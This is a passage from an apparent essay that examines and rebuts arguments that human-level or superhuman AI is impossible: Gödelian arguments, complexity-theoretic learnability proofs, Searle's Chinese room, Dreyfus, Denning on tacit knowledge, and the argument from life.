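Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the mathematician claims certainty only about P-sentences. He imagines a system that always answers correctly whether a given computation runs forever. It can privately believe that all its answers are right without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence isn't a P-sentence and the system never has to answer it. This shows that some systems can trust themselves consistently, but not that Penrose's own argument can be made precise. According to Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply freely to statements about truth and provability themselves. Such notions are hard to keep consistent, as "This sentence is false" shows. In *Penrose New Argument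 and Paradox*, Johannes Stern found that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He also found a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but only because of a feature that he considers pathological.

Penrose's critics also point out that mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood refuted it. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns the ideal standard by which they do so. He asks how mere computers could strive for an ideal that lies beyond computation. But a system can get closer to a standard that it cannot meet in every case. A program that checks proofs and retracts the faulty ones does this, and so does a careful mathematician. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that if people expect a machine to be infallible,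 "it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

Most logicians reject the Gödelian arguments. Holub (2020) quotes Putnam's verdict, "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple". *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes Daryl McCullough's review of Penrose's book. McCullough agreed that people cannot formalise their own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound, but he saw this as a limit on reasoning about one's own reasoning, which would also apply to a machine that reasoned about itself.

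### Superhuman mathematics without the Gödel sentence

Even if Lucas were right, a machine could be better at mathematics than every human, as he acknowledged. He expected machines to outdo human minds in many respects, and called the question he argued they cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". In 1990 he wrote that his argument shows that the mind is only "one respect better" than any given machine.

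Suppose a machine proved every theorem that humans have ever proved, and a thousand more that nobody had managed to prove. It would still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence. Even if a human could see that this sentence was true, the machine would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in mathematics, because greatly exceeding the best humans does not require beating them at everything.

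Formal systems can generally prove the theorems in mathematics journals. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. A computer can list every theorem of ZFC by generating all possible proofs in order of length, so it would eventually reach every ordinary theorem that a human could prove. This would take far too long to be practical, but the obstacle is time rather than Gödel's theorem, and clever search can reduce the time needed.

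Lucas and Penrose also had an idealised mathematician in mind, with unlimited time and no uncorrected errors. To match human intelligence, an AI only has to match real mathematicians, who each prove a finite number of theorems in a lifetime. David Boyer argued in 1983 that a machine could therefore reproduce any person's entire output. Lucas replied that what matters is what a living person *could* still do. Penrose replied that a programmer would already need to understand mathematics to store all the right answers in advance. They are right that a list of stored answers explains nothing about how people think, but Gödel's theorem does not show that real mathematicians ever do anything a computer can't.

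By late 2026, AI had produced mathematics that would have made any human famous, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s.

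Computer-checked proofs do not refute Lucas, who never denied that machines could prove hard theorems. Each is a proof in a formal system, which still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.

The results are harder for Penrose to explain. He set out to disprove the assumption that "the procedures of computational AI" could lead to a robot that does mathematics intelligently, and he predicted that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He could still say that today's systems lack understanding, or that people like Alpöge supplied it. But if a system can help to answer a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 150 years, then either much of the best mathematics doesn't require understanding of Penrose's kind, or a computer can have it.

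### Every case and the cases that matter

Many arguments from uncomputability wrongly assume that if no algorithm decides every case, no algorithm does well on the cases that matter. In file compression, for example, no algorithm can find the shortest possible description of every file, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Yet ordinary software easily shrinks a file containing a million copies of the letter A, and it shrinks novels and spreadsheets well enough to be useful. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason, but that does not stop computable agents from doing well.

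Keller (2023), in *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, makes this mistake about learning. Keller defines general intelligence as the ability to discover arbitrary computable patterns in arbitrary data, and correctly notes that every learning algorithm misses some computable pattern. No algorithm can be generally intelligent by that definition, but the pattern a given learner misses may be one that nobody would ever need to learn.

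Keller thinks that the limit does not apply to humans, because they do mathematics and write programs, tasks for which no general algorithm exists. But humans have no general method for these tasks either. Programmers regularly write code that freezes because they failed to see that a loop would never end. They still write useful software, and a computer would not have to solve the halting problem to do the same.

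## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

AI developers mostly train their programs on data, so they don't need the equations of the brain that Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can obtain. But in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that training cannot produce human-level AI either, because it would take an astronomical amount of time and data. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could match it in principle, but they deny that machine learning can achieve this in practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They think any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

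### Learning to behave like a person

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a human. Ingenia can get as many examples as necessary of situations paired with what people did in them, all free of errors and bias. Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. Given a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, Ingenia must find a program of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

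Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where:

- D is the distribution of pairs (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is a human's behaviour in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s.
- n is the maximum length of s in bits.
- A(s) is what Ingenia's program does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might display in situation s.
- |B_s| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like.
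- ε(n) and δ(n) can be small, but they must not shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and in each situation 50 of them are human-like. A program that picks at random will behave like a human 5% of the time. If n is 1,000 and both margins are 1/n, Ingenia needs a program that behaves like a human 5.1% of the time, and the learning method has to find such a program in only one of every 1,000 attempts.

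Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately make the task this undemanding. They reason that if even this version is intractable, engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a harder problem. They also assume that a suitable program exists and can run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it.

### The proof

The "Ingenia theorem" is that AI-by-Learning is intractable. Its proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Someone receives samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two cases holds:

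1. Some efficient program M of size at most k always predicts y from x, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. No program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. For every such M, Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The problem is to determine which case it is, and encryption shows why this can be hard even though the cases are so different. Suppose y is one bit of an encrypted version of x. A short program that contains the key predicts y perfectly, which is case 1. If y is instead a fresh coin toss each time, no program can predict it, which is case 2. Anyone who could tell these apart without the key would have found a weakness in the cipher.

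The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some learning method L solves AI-by-Learning in a feasible time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K = k, and let L learn from the samples.
3. Test the program that L produces on new samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

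In case 1 a good program exists, so L will find one that beats chance if it is run enough times. In case 2 no such program exists. For example, if one run of L in a hundred in case 1 produces a program that is right 51% of the time, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%, and a million new samples are enough to distinguish 51% from 50%. L would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a feasible time. That problem is NP-hard, so L cannot exist unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most experts doubt.

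### Two meanings of D

The proof works if L can learn from *any* distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in the second step of the proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, such as the encrypted bits. A method that learns human behaviour well might learn nothing from encrypted bits, and then the remaining steps fail. Van Rooij and colleagues' appendix requires L to succeed "regardless of the distribution", which is far more than building a human-like AI requires.

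The proof shows that for every fast learning method there is some distribution it cannot learn. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that no fast method can learn one particular distribution, the human one. The first claim does not imply the second. Even if every burglar will meet a lock he cannot pick, some burglar may be able to pick the lock on your front door.

Computer scientists have long known that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that a general method for learning circuits would break cryptography. If the Ingenia theorem is about arbitrary distributions, it is another result of this kind, and "AI-by-Learning" is a misleading name for the problem.

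Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a single logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false values that meet every condition on a list. SAT is NP-hard, but if each condition mentions at most two variables, a fast algorithm always finds the answer. Anyone who calls a particular SAT puzzle intractable must therefore first examine its conditions.

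The same point undermines the claim that Ingenia's ideal circumstances make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data makes Ingenia's problem easier than the one engineers face, but having to handle every possible distribution makes it harder, and nobody has shown that it is easier overall.

### Image recognition as a test case

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with image labels. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels such as "zebra" or "teapot". A well-known competition used 1,000 of these labels, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Let s be a photograph, b its label and D the distribution of labelled photographs. If L can learn to do slightly better than chance, then running L on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and testing the programs it produces leads to the same contradiction. The proof would therefore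 show that nobody can train a program to label these photographs even slightly better than chance.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network whose top five guesses included the correct label for about 85% of the competition's test photographs. Five random guesses would have included it 0.5% of the time.

Guerzhoy admits that ImageNet could conceivably be an intractable problem that researchers solved by luck, and therefore gives the easier example of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner could try every whole number on the scale as the dividing line and keep the one that best fits a few thousand examples. A computer can do this in moments, yet the proof would imply that the task is intractable.

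The proof never uses anything about human thought, so van Rooij and colleagues can't defend it by replying that human thought has an unlimited range whereas labelling photographs is a narrow task. For that reply to work, the proof would need a step that holds for human thought but fails for labelling photographs. They also argue that, because language and reasoning have this unlimited range, engineers can't build a mind piece by piece. If engineers could make every piece and join the pieces together in a feasible time, they would have a feasible way to make the whole, which contradicts the theorem. This argument has the same problem as the reply, because it too relies on the theorem being about human thought.

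### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Showing that learning human behaviour is NP-hard would require converting every instance of a known hard problem into examples of human behaviour, so that learning to imitate them would solve the problem. This requires knowing which sets of examples count as human. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since people playing chess nearly always make legal moves, for instance, and people writing English rarely produce random letters.

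The proof would also have to account for inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner can do well on everything, but a learner whose biases suit its subject can do very well. Krizhevsky's network was convolutional, meaning that it detected the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. This bias suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find equally good biases for general intelligence, but nobody has proved that they can't.

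Guerzhoy says that a proof repaired to avoid both problems would have to rest on unlearnable human behaviour that is interesting in its own right. Some human behaviour is provably hard to learn, but a program's failure to learn it would not make the program less intelligent than a human. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce results that are infeasible to predict. For example, someone with a pencil could encrypt letters using a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers as long as the message. No program could learn to predict the encrypted letters without the pad, but neither could another human. If the examples included the pad and the person's working, a program could easily learn the method.

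Children are a further problem for any such proof. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human cognition is computation, so a child's brain runs some learning algorithm. The child learns to behave like an adult within about 20 years, using innate biases and the examples of other people. Children can also act, ask questions and be corrected, which Ingenia's samples don't allow. But a machine could do those things too, and van Rooij and colleagues say their result holds whatever means the engineer uses.

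Even a correct proof about human-like behaviour might not apply to human-level intelligence. In the formal statement, a program succeeds only when it does something a human might do, so a brilliant Go move that no human would consider would count as a failure. AlphaZero surpassed people at Go by playing against itself rather than by imitating them. A machine could similarly match humans in nearly every field while behaving quite unlike them.

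### The defence since 2024

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested on X that it matters that D is not completely arbitrary, since the proof allows only "polytime-sampleable" distributions. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that a distribution is sampleable if an algorithm can turn random bits into text that follows it. "Polytime" means the algorithm is fast. Human behaviour presumably meets this condition if brains are efficient computers.

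However, the encrypted bits also meet the condition, since anyone with the key can produce them quickly. Another example is to choose two 300-digit primes at random and write down their product followed by the primes. This is easy to do, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the primes from the product. The condition therefore allows distributions that nothing could feasibly learn to predict and that have no known connection with how people behave.

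Fortnow suggests that machine learning handles such cases by giving probabilities when it cannot compute the answer. He considers a model trained on the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random key into a long string that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. He proves that if the model fits this output at least as well as a uniform distribution does, the model must itself be almost uniform. It treats the output as random, much as people treat dice rolls as random because they are too hard to predict, even though dice obey the laws of mechanics.

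Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a more cautious version of the theorem from a talk by van Rooij: learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is closer to what the proof establishes, although the missing assumptions, which every successful learning system makes, are about the data as much as the models.

Van Rooij and Guest restated the stronger conclusion in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, "Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". They warn psychologists not to replace human participants with AI systems, mistake prediction for explanation, or try to automate cognitive science. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources, technology companies "won't even be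 able to get close" to human-level cognition. She cites the earlier research as support. The university's account includes no response to Guerzhoy's rebuttal, which appeared in the same journal as the original proof.

Much of the advice to psychologists is sound whether or not the theorem holds. Guest points out that people made accurate tide tables long before they knew what causes tides, and a program that predicts what people will say may likewise explain nothing about why they say it.

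The theorem is hard to reconcile with the performance of language models. Fortnow estimates that a leading model can take an input of about a million tokens of three or four bytes each, so n is already around 30 million bits. According to the theorem, once n is large, no feasible method could reliably find a program that beats chance even slightly. Models may use such long inputs imperfectly, but they continue human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems only appear human-like in weak tests, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Stricter tests often do expose odd failures, but a model that fails some of them can still do better than chance, which is all the theorem concerns. And if every favourable result is discounted in advance, the proof is the only support left for their claim.

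The paper also says that AI will be wrong in "exponentially many situations". This may be true, but a program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in nearly all of them. For example, 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ different situations, so a program that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against claims that AGI is inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a method that provably finds it. That standard is too demanding, because engineers trained working neural networks for decades without a proof that training would succeed.

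### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of alleged obstacle. The examples in this table are his.

| Alleged obstacle | Claim about human-level language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
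| Intractable | A computer could produce it only with infeasible resources | Fodor's argument from the "frame problem" |
| Unlearnable | A feasible program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Unrepresentable | No setting of a language model's weights would produce it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | Producing it is not a computational process at all | Noam Chomsky's remark that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking |

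The frame problem is roughly how to work out which of one's beliefs a new event should change. It is intractable in general, but people don't always solve it perfectly, so Guerzhoy takes Fodor to show only that human-level language *may* be intractable. Guerzhoy links "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, to older programs that chose each word based only on the previous few. Such a program cannot add two long numbers because it cannot use all the digits at once.

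Sorting the arguments this way makes it clearer what evidence would count against them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer cannot represent certain functions. Their proof is correct, but it does not apply to networks with more layers, which can approximate practically any function according to the universal approximation theorem. Guerzhoy therefore concludes that many arguments that seem to concern what networks can represent actually concern what they can learn. One example is LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, but whether it can learn one from text is an open question.

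Claims about learning are also easier to test. In 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got incorrect completions. They argued that any model trained only on text would fail at this problem. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy notes two possibilities, that GPT-2 was too small or that a model can learn something like arithmetic from text alone, and neither supports the prediction.

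None of the five kinds of argument includes a proof that applies to human-level language. Guerzhoy says this is usually because cognitive science is not yet precise enough, or because worst-case results don't cover typical cases.

### Evolution and P ≠ NP

Arguments that human-level AI is intractable normally assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Guerzhoy argues that this assumption is awkward for sceptics who are also physicalists, because they believe that a physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an unlikely event. That doubt is unusual among experts but not absurd.

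Some sceptics have applied complexity theory to evolution. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) discusses theories in which people think efficiently because evolution designed their minds to do so. It proves that in its models of three such theories, no algorithm can reliably find the right design with a reasonable amount of resources. These theories move the hard work from the brain to evolution, "but the work remains hard". In a fourth model, evolution only has to select a general ability to solve problems, which is tractable but leaves the hard work to the brain.

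Guerzhoy's choice between P = NP and a miracle leaves out a third possibility, that the problem evolution solved was not one of the hard cases. NP-hardness is about solving every instance of a problem as the instances grow, whereas evolution solved one instance of a fixed size over billions of years. Finding the shortest route around 20 towns does not show that P = NP, and neither does the evolution of humans. It is therefore consistent to believe both that P ≠ NP and that evolution needed no exceptional luck.

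This third possibility does not help the sceptic. If evolution could feasibly produce intelligent beings, worst-case theorems do not show that doing so is infeasible for engineers. A sceptic can still say that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, but that is a claim about the history of life, and complexity theory provides no evidence for it.

### Whether complexity limits superintelligence

A broader argument allows that machines might match people but denies that they could go far beyond them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, reconstructs it from remarks by the writer Ramez Naam and others. In outline:

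1. Most tasks that require intelligence belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. So the most intelligent agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

The third step is sound for some problems. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is a million times faster can increase n by only 20. But if the task takes n² steps, the same computer can handle problems a thousand times as large. Complexity classes also ignore how long each step takes, so two agents facing the same complexity limit can differ greatly in speed.

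Gwern's main reply is that worst cases are not typical. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet people have found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. Programs routinely solve SAT puzzles with millions of variables, because puzzles that come from real planning or engineering have structure that the programs can exploit. Finding a proof of limited length is also NP-hard in general, but Wiles still proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

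When people can't find an exact answer, an approximate one is usually good enough. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities and towns that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, a difference too small to matter to anyone planning the trip. People can also change the problem to make it easier, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

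Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016, the best chess program was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Because chess is competitive, a player who makes slightly better moves can win the whole prize, and the same is often true in business and war. In other fields, a slightly better answer is worth only slightly more, and the sceptic's fourth step may hold there.

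Computational complexity limits humans as much as machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. So an intractable problem cannot keep a machine from overtaking humans if humans can't solve it either.

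A superintelligence would probably still be unable to do some things, such as break a well-designed cipher by calculation alone. But spies seldom need to do that. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had planted bugs in computers intercepted in the post, tapped the cables between data centres and obtained keys by other means, none of which required breaking the mathematics of encryption.

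## Whether intelligence needs understanding, a body or a life

Some critics of AI argue that however much a computer can calculate or learn, it lacks something intelligence requires, such as understanding, a human body or life. An argument of this kind may imply that machines will fail at certain tasks, or it may only give a reason not to call them intelligent, however well they perform. Only an argument that implies failure could count against superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which depends on performance.

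### Searle's Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear the story assume he didn't eat the hamburger, although they aren't told so. Schank's programs could give similar answers using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded the programs literally understood the stories.

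Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected that conclusion with a thought experiment. He imagines himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to send out in response to others. People outside the room send in stories and questions, and treat the symbols he sends out as answers. Eventually the answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't know what any of them mean.

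His target is "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough to produce understanding. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

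According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things too, since a stomach also turns inputs into outputs and can be described as running a program.

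But something inside a person can have an ability that the person lacks. The philosopher Jack Copeland, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if the catcher can't do the mathematics. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be about Searle, whose memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand is not evidence that nobody does. As for the stomach, an interpreter could invent a code that translated digestion into Chinese conversation, but the interpreter, not the stomach, would be producing the conversation.

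These replies show only that Searle hasn't proved the system doesn't understand Chinese, not that it does. Intuition is a poor guide here because the real procedure would be nothing like a man shuffling a few cards. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per word. At one operation a second, Searle would take more than 6,000 years to produce one word.

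Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can see and handle hamburgers. Searle says they have already conceded that understanding takes more than running a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the incoming symbols come from the camera and some of the outgoing ones move the arms. He doesn't know where the symbols come from or what they do, and they mean no more to him than before. But defenders of the reply think the robot would understand, not the man inside it.

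Searle treats brain emulation the same way. He imagines a man working the valves of a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The network produces the right answers, but in Searle's view neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and it is absurd to think that the two together do. He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain's biology, and that a program copies only the pattern of the brain's activity.

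### A superintelligence in the room

Even if Searle is right, his argument does not limit what a program can do, because he assumes that the answers are perfect. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese for a proof of an unsolved conjecture and the recipe for a new antibiotic, and the rules produce better answers than any human could. Searle would still be matching shapes, but the proof would be valid and the antibiotic would kill bacteria. He could therefore accept that a machine outperforms humans at everything and still deny that it understands anything. That machine would be a superintelligence if intelligence is defined by performance alone.

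The Chinese room argument fits badly with the claim, which people sometimes add, that a machine without understanding is bound to fail at something. That claim may be true, but it implies that flawless behaviour would prove understanding, which Searle denies.

Searle accepts that a machine could think, writing that "we are precisely such machines." He also accepts that people might build an artefact that thinks, perhaps with a chemistry different from the brain's. But he objects to the idea that a machine could think *solely* because it runs the right program.

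### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, expected certain machines to perform badly. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) describes five stages in learning a skill such as driving. A novice follows explicit rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the sound of the engine, which words can't adequately describe. A competent driver notices more details than they can consider, so they have to choose a plan, and they feel responsible if it goes wrong. A proficient driver who approaches a bend in the rain sees immediately that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert slows down in the right way without deciding anything.

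Chess players go through the same stages. Grandmasters can play well at five to ten seconds a move, which leaves little time for analysis, and a master can distinguish an estimated 50,000 types of position. If experts don't use rules, programmers who ask them for their rules will get something closer to the rules beginners use. This is a good argument against building an expert out of stated rules.

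Dreyfus recognised that this argument does not apply to neural networks. Training a network changes the strengths of its connections, so past experience affects how it responds to new situations without anyone storing a rule. He worried instead that a network may rely on a similarity no human would use, because any two things are similar in countless ways. A column in Communications of the ACM describes one example, a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma that made mistakes when harmless moles had surgical markings next to them.

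Dreyfus thought that people generalise in similar ways because they have similar bodies. Their brains have the same innate structure, their bodies affect what they encounter first and most often, such as objects within reach, and similar outcomes satisfy them. A network without a body has no front or back, no preferred direction of movement and no feelings about success or failure. He thought such a network would almost certainly not learn to see what is relevant to people, and would seem "hopelessly stupid" to us.

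Language models have mostly refuted this prediction. They have no bodies, but they can hold conversations and easily work out that the man didn't eat the burned hamburger. Dreyfus's *Why we do not have to worry about speaking the language*, written before language models existed, accepted that conversation with computers in ordinary language was possible in principle, but doubted that the techniques of the time would come close to it. He may have been right about those techniques, since today's are different.

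Dreyfus may still have been right that human-like generalisation has to start with human bodies. People with bodies wrote the text that language models learn from, and it reflects their sense of what matters. A model can learn from that text without a body of its own. Physical skills are harder to learn this way because people write less about them, and LeCun's remark that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions fits Dreyfus's view. But engineers can give a machine a body, so even a need for one does not rule out intelligent machines.

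### Denning on tacit knowledge

The computer scientist Peter Denning thinks that even a robot would lack knowledge that human-level intelligence requires. Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, argues that AI took a wrong turn in 1950, when Turing assumed that intelligence could exist without a body. The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words. Denning divides it into common sense, everyday interactions, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, gives the main steps, which amount to this:

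1. A computer can use only what has a physical encoding that it can process.
2. Tacit knowledge cannot have such an encoding.
3. Human-level intelligence requires tacit knowledge.
4. So no computer will have human-level intelligence.

Denning's evidence includes Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to build a database of common-sense facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but these were not enough to make computer programs experts. Denning also points out that a virtuoso violinist can't tell a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

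Both examples show that people can't *state* much of what they know, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that a machine can't *acquire* it. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Denning and Rousse argue from the first claim to the second, reasoning that tacit knowledge "cannot be recorded", so a machine is unlikely to be able to infer it from recorded data.

Face recognition shows what is wrong with this step. You can recognise your sister instantly, but you probably couldn't describe her face well enough for a stranger to find her in a crowd. The Communications of the ACM column on melanoma detection explains that programmers made no progress when they tried to write down explicit knowledge for such tasks. Machines learned to do them once there was plenty of labelled data. A network takes in a photograph and outputs a name, and the training procedure then adjusts the network's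 connections to make the right name more likely. After enough examples, it can recognise the same people in new photographs. Nobody has to state a rule for recognising a face, and extracting one from the finished network would be very hard.

The photographs record the results of people recognising faces, though not how they do it, and a network can learn its own way of getting the same results. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball". Few of them could state the rule, but their writing is evidence of it. Children, too, learn the rule from examples, without access to their parents' tacit knowledge.

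Denning even says that neural networks form their own tacit knowledge, which humans can't understand. If so, a machine can have knowledge that nobody can state. According to the announcement, Denning thinks this knowledge will remain alien to ours and will not amount to human-level intelligence. But a machine can do the same task as a person using very different knowledge, as AlphaZero does in Go.

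Some tacit knowledge may leave too few traces for a machine to learn from existing records. For instance, text contains very little of what a potter feels through the fingertips. A machine might need sensitive hands and a lot of practice to learn pottery, as people do. This is a reason to doubt that text alone is enough for human-level intelligence, but not a reason to doubt that a machine could have it.

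Denning also says that a robot violinist could not grasp how a musician feels while playing, because it has no biological body. That may be true, but if the audience couldn't hear any difference, the robot would still play as well as the musician. In the Communications of the ACM column, Denning and Rousse similarly argue that machines can't care about anything or make commitments, and note that people blame the designers when a language model causes damage. But companies make binding commitments without having bodies or moods, and who is responsible for the damage is a separate question from what the machine can do.

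### The argument from life

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that algorithms can't do something that even bacteria can do to a limited extent. Their argument is about affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present, given its goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. In outline:

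1. A general intelligence must be able to discover and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and properties it starts with.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover new affordances, and cannot be a general intelligence.

Their main example is an engine block. It is meant to propel a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Someone who knows only that it makes a good paperweight can't infer that it will crack a coconut.

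On this view, organisms can discover such uses because they have goals of their own. They constantly build and repair themselves, so things can be good or bad for them. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) lists this among three fundamental differences between living things and algorithms. Roli and colleagues argue that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it cannot tell which of an object's countless properties are relevant.

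They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. The robot might bump into the block and learn that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to think this more useful than learning that the block can move to the left. If the solution takes several steps and the early ones bring no visible progress, the robot can only succeed by luck.

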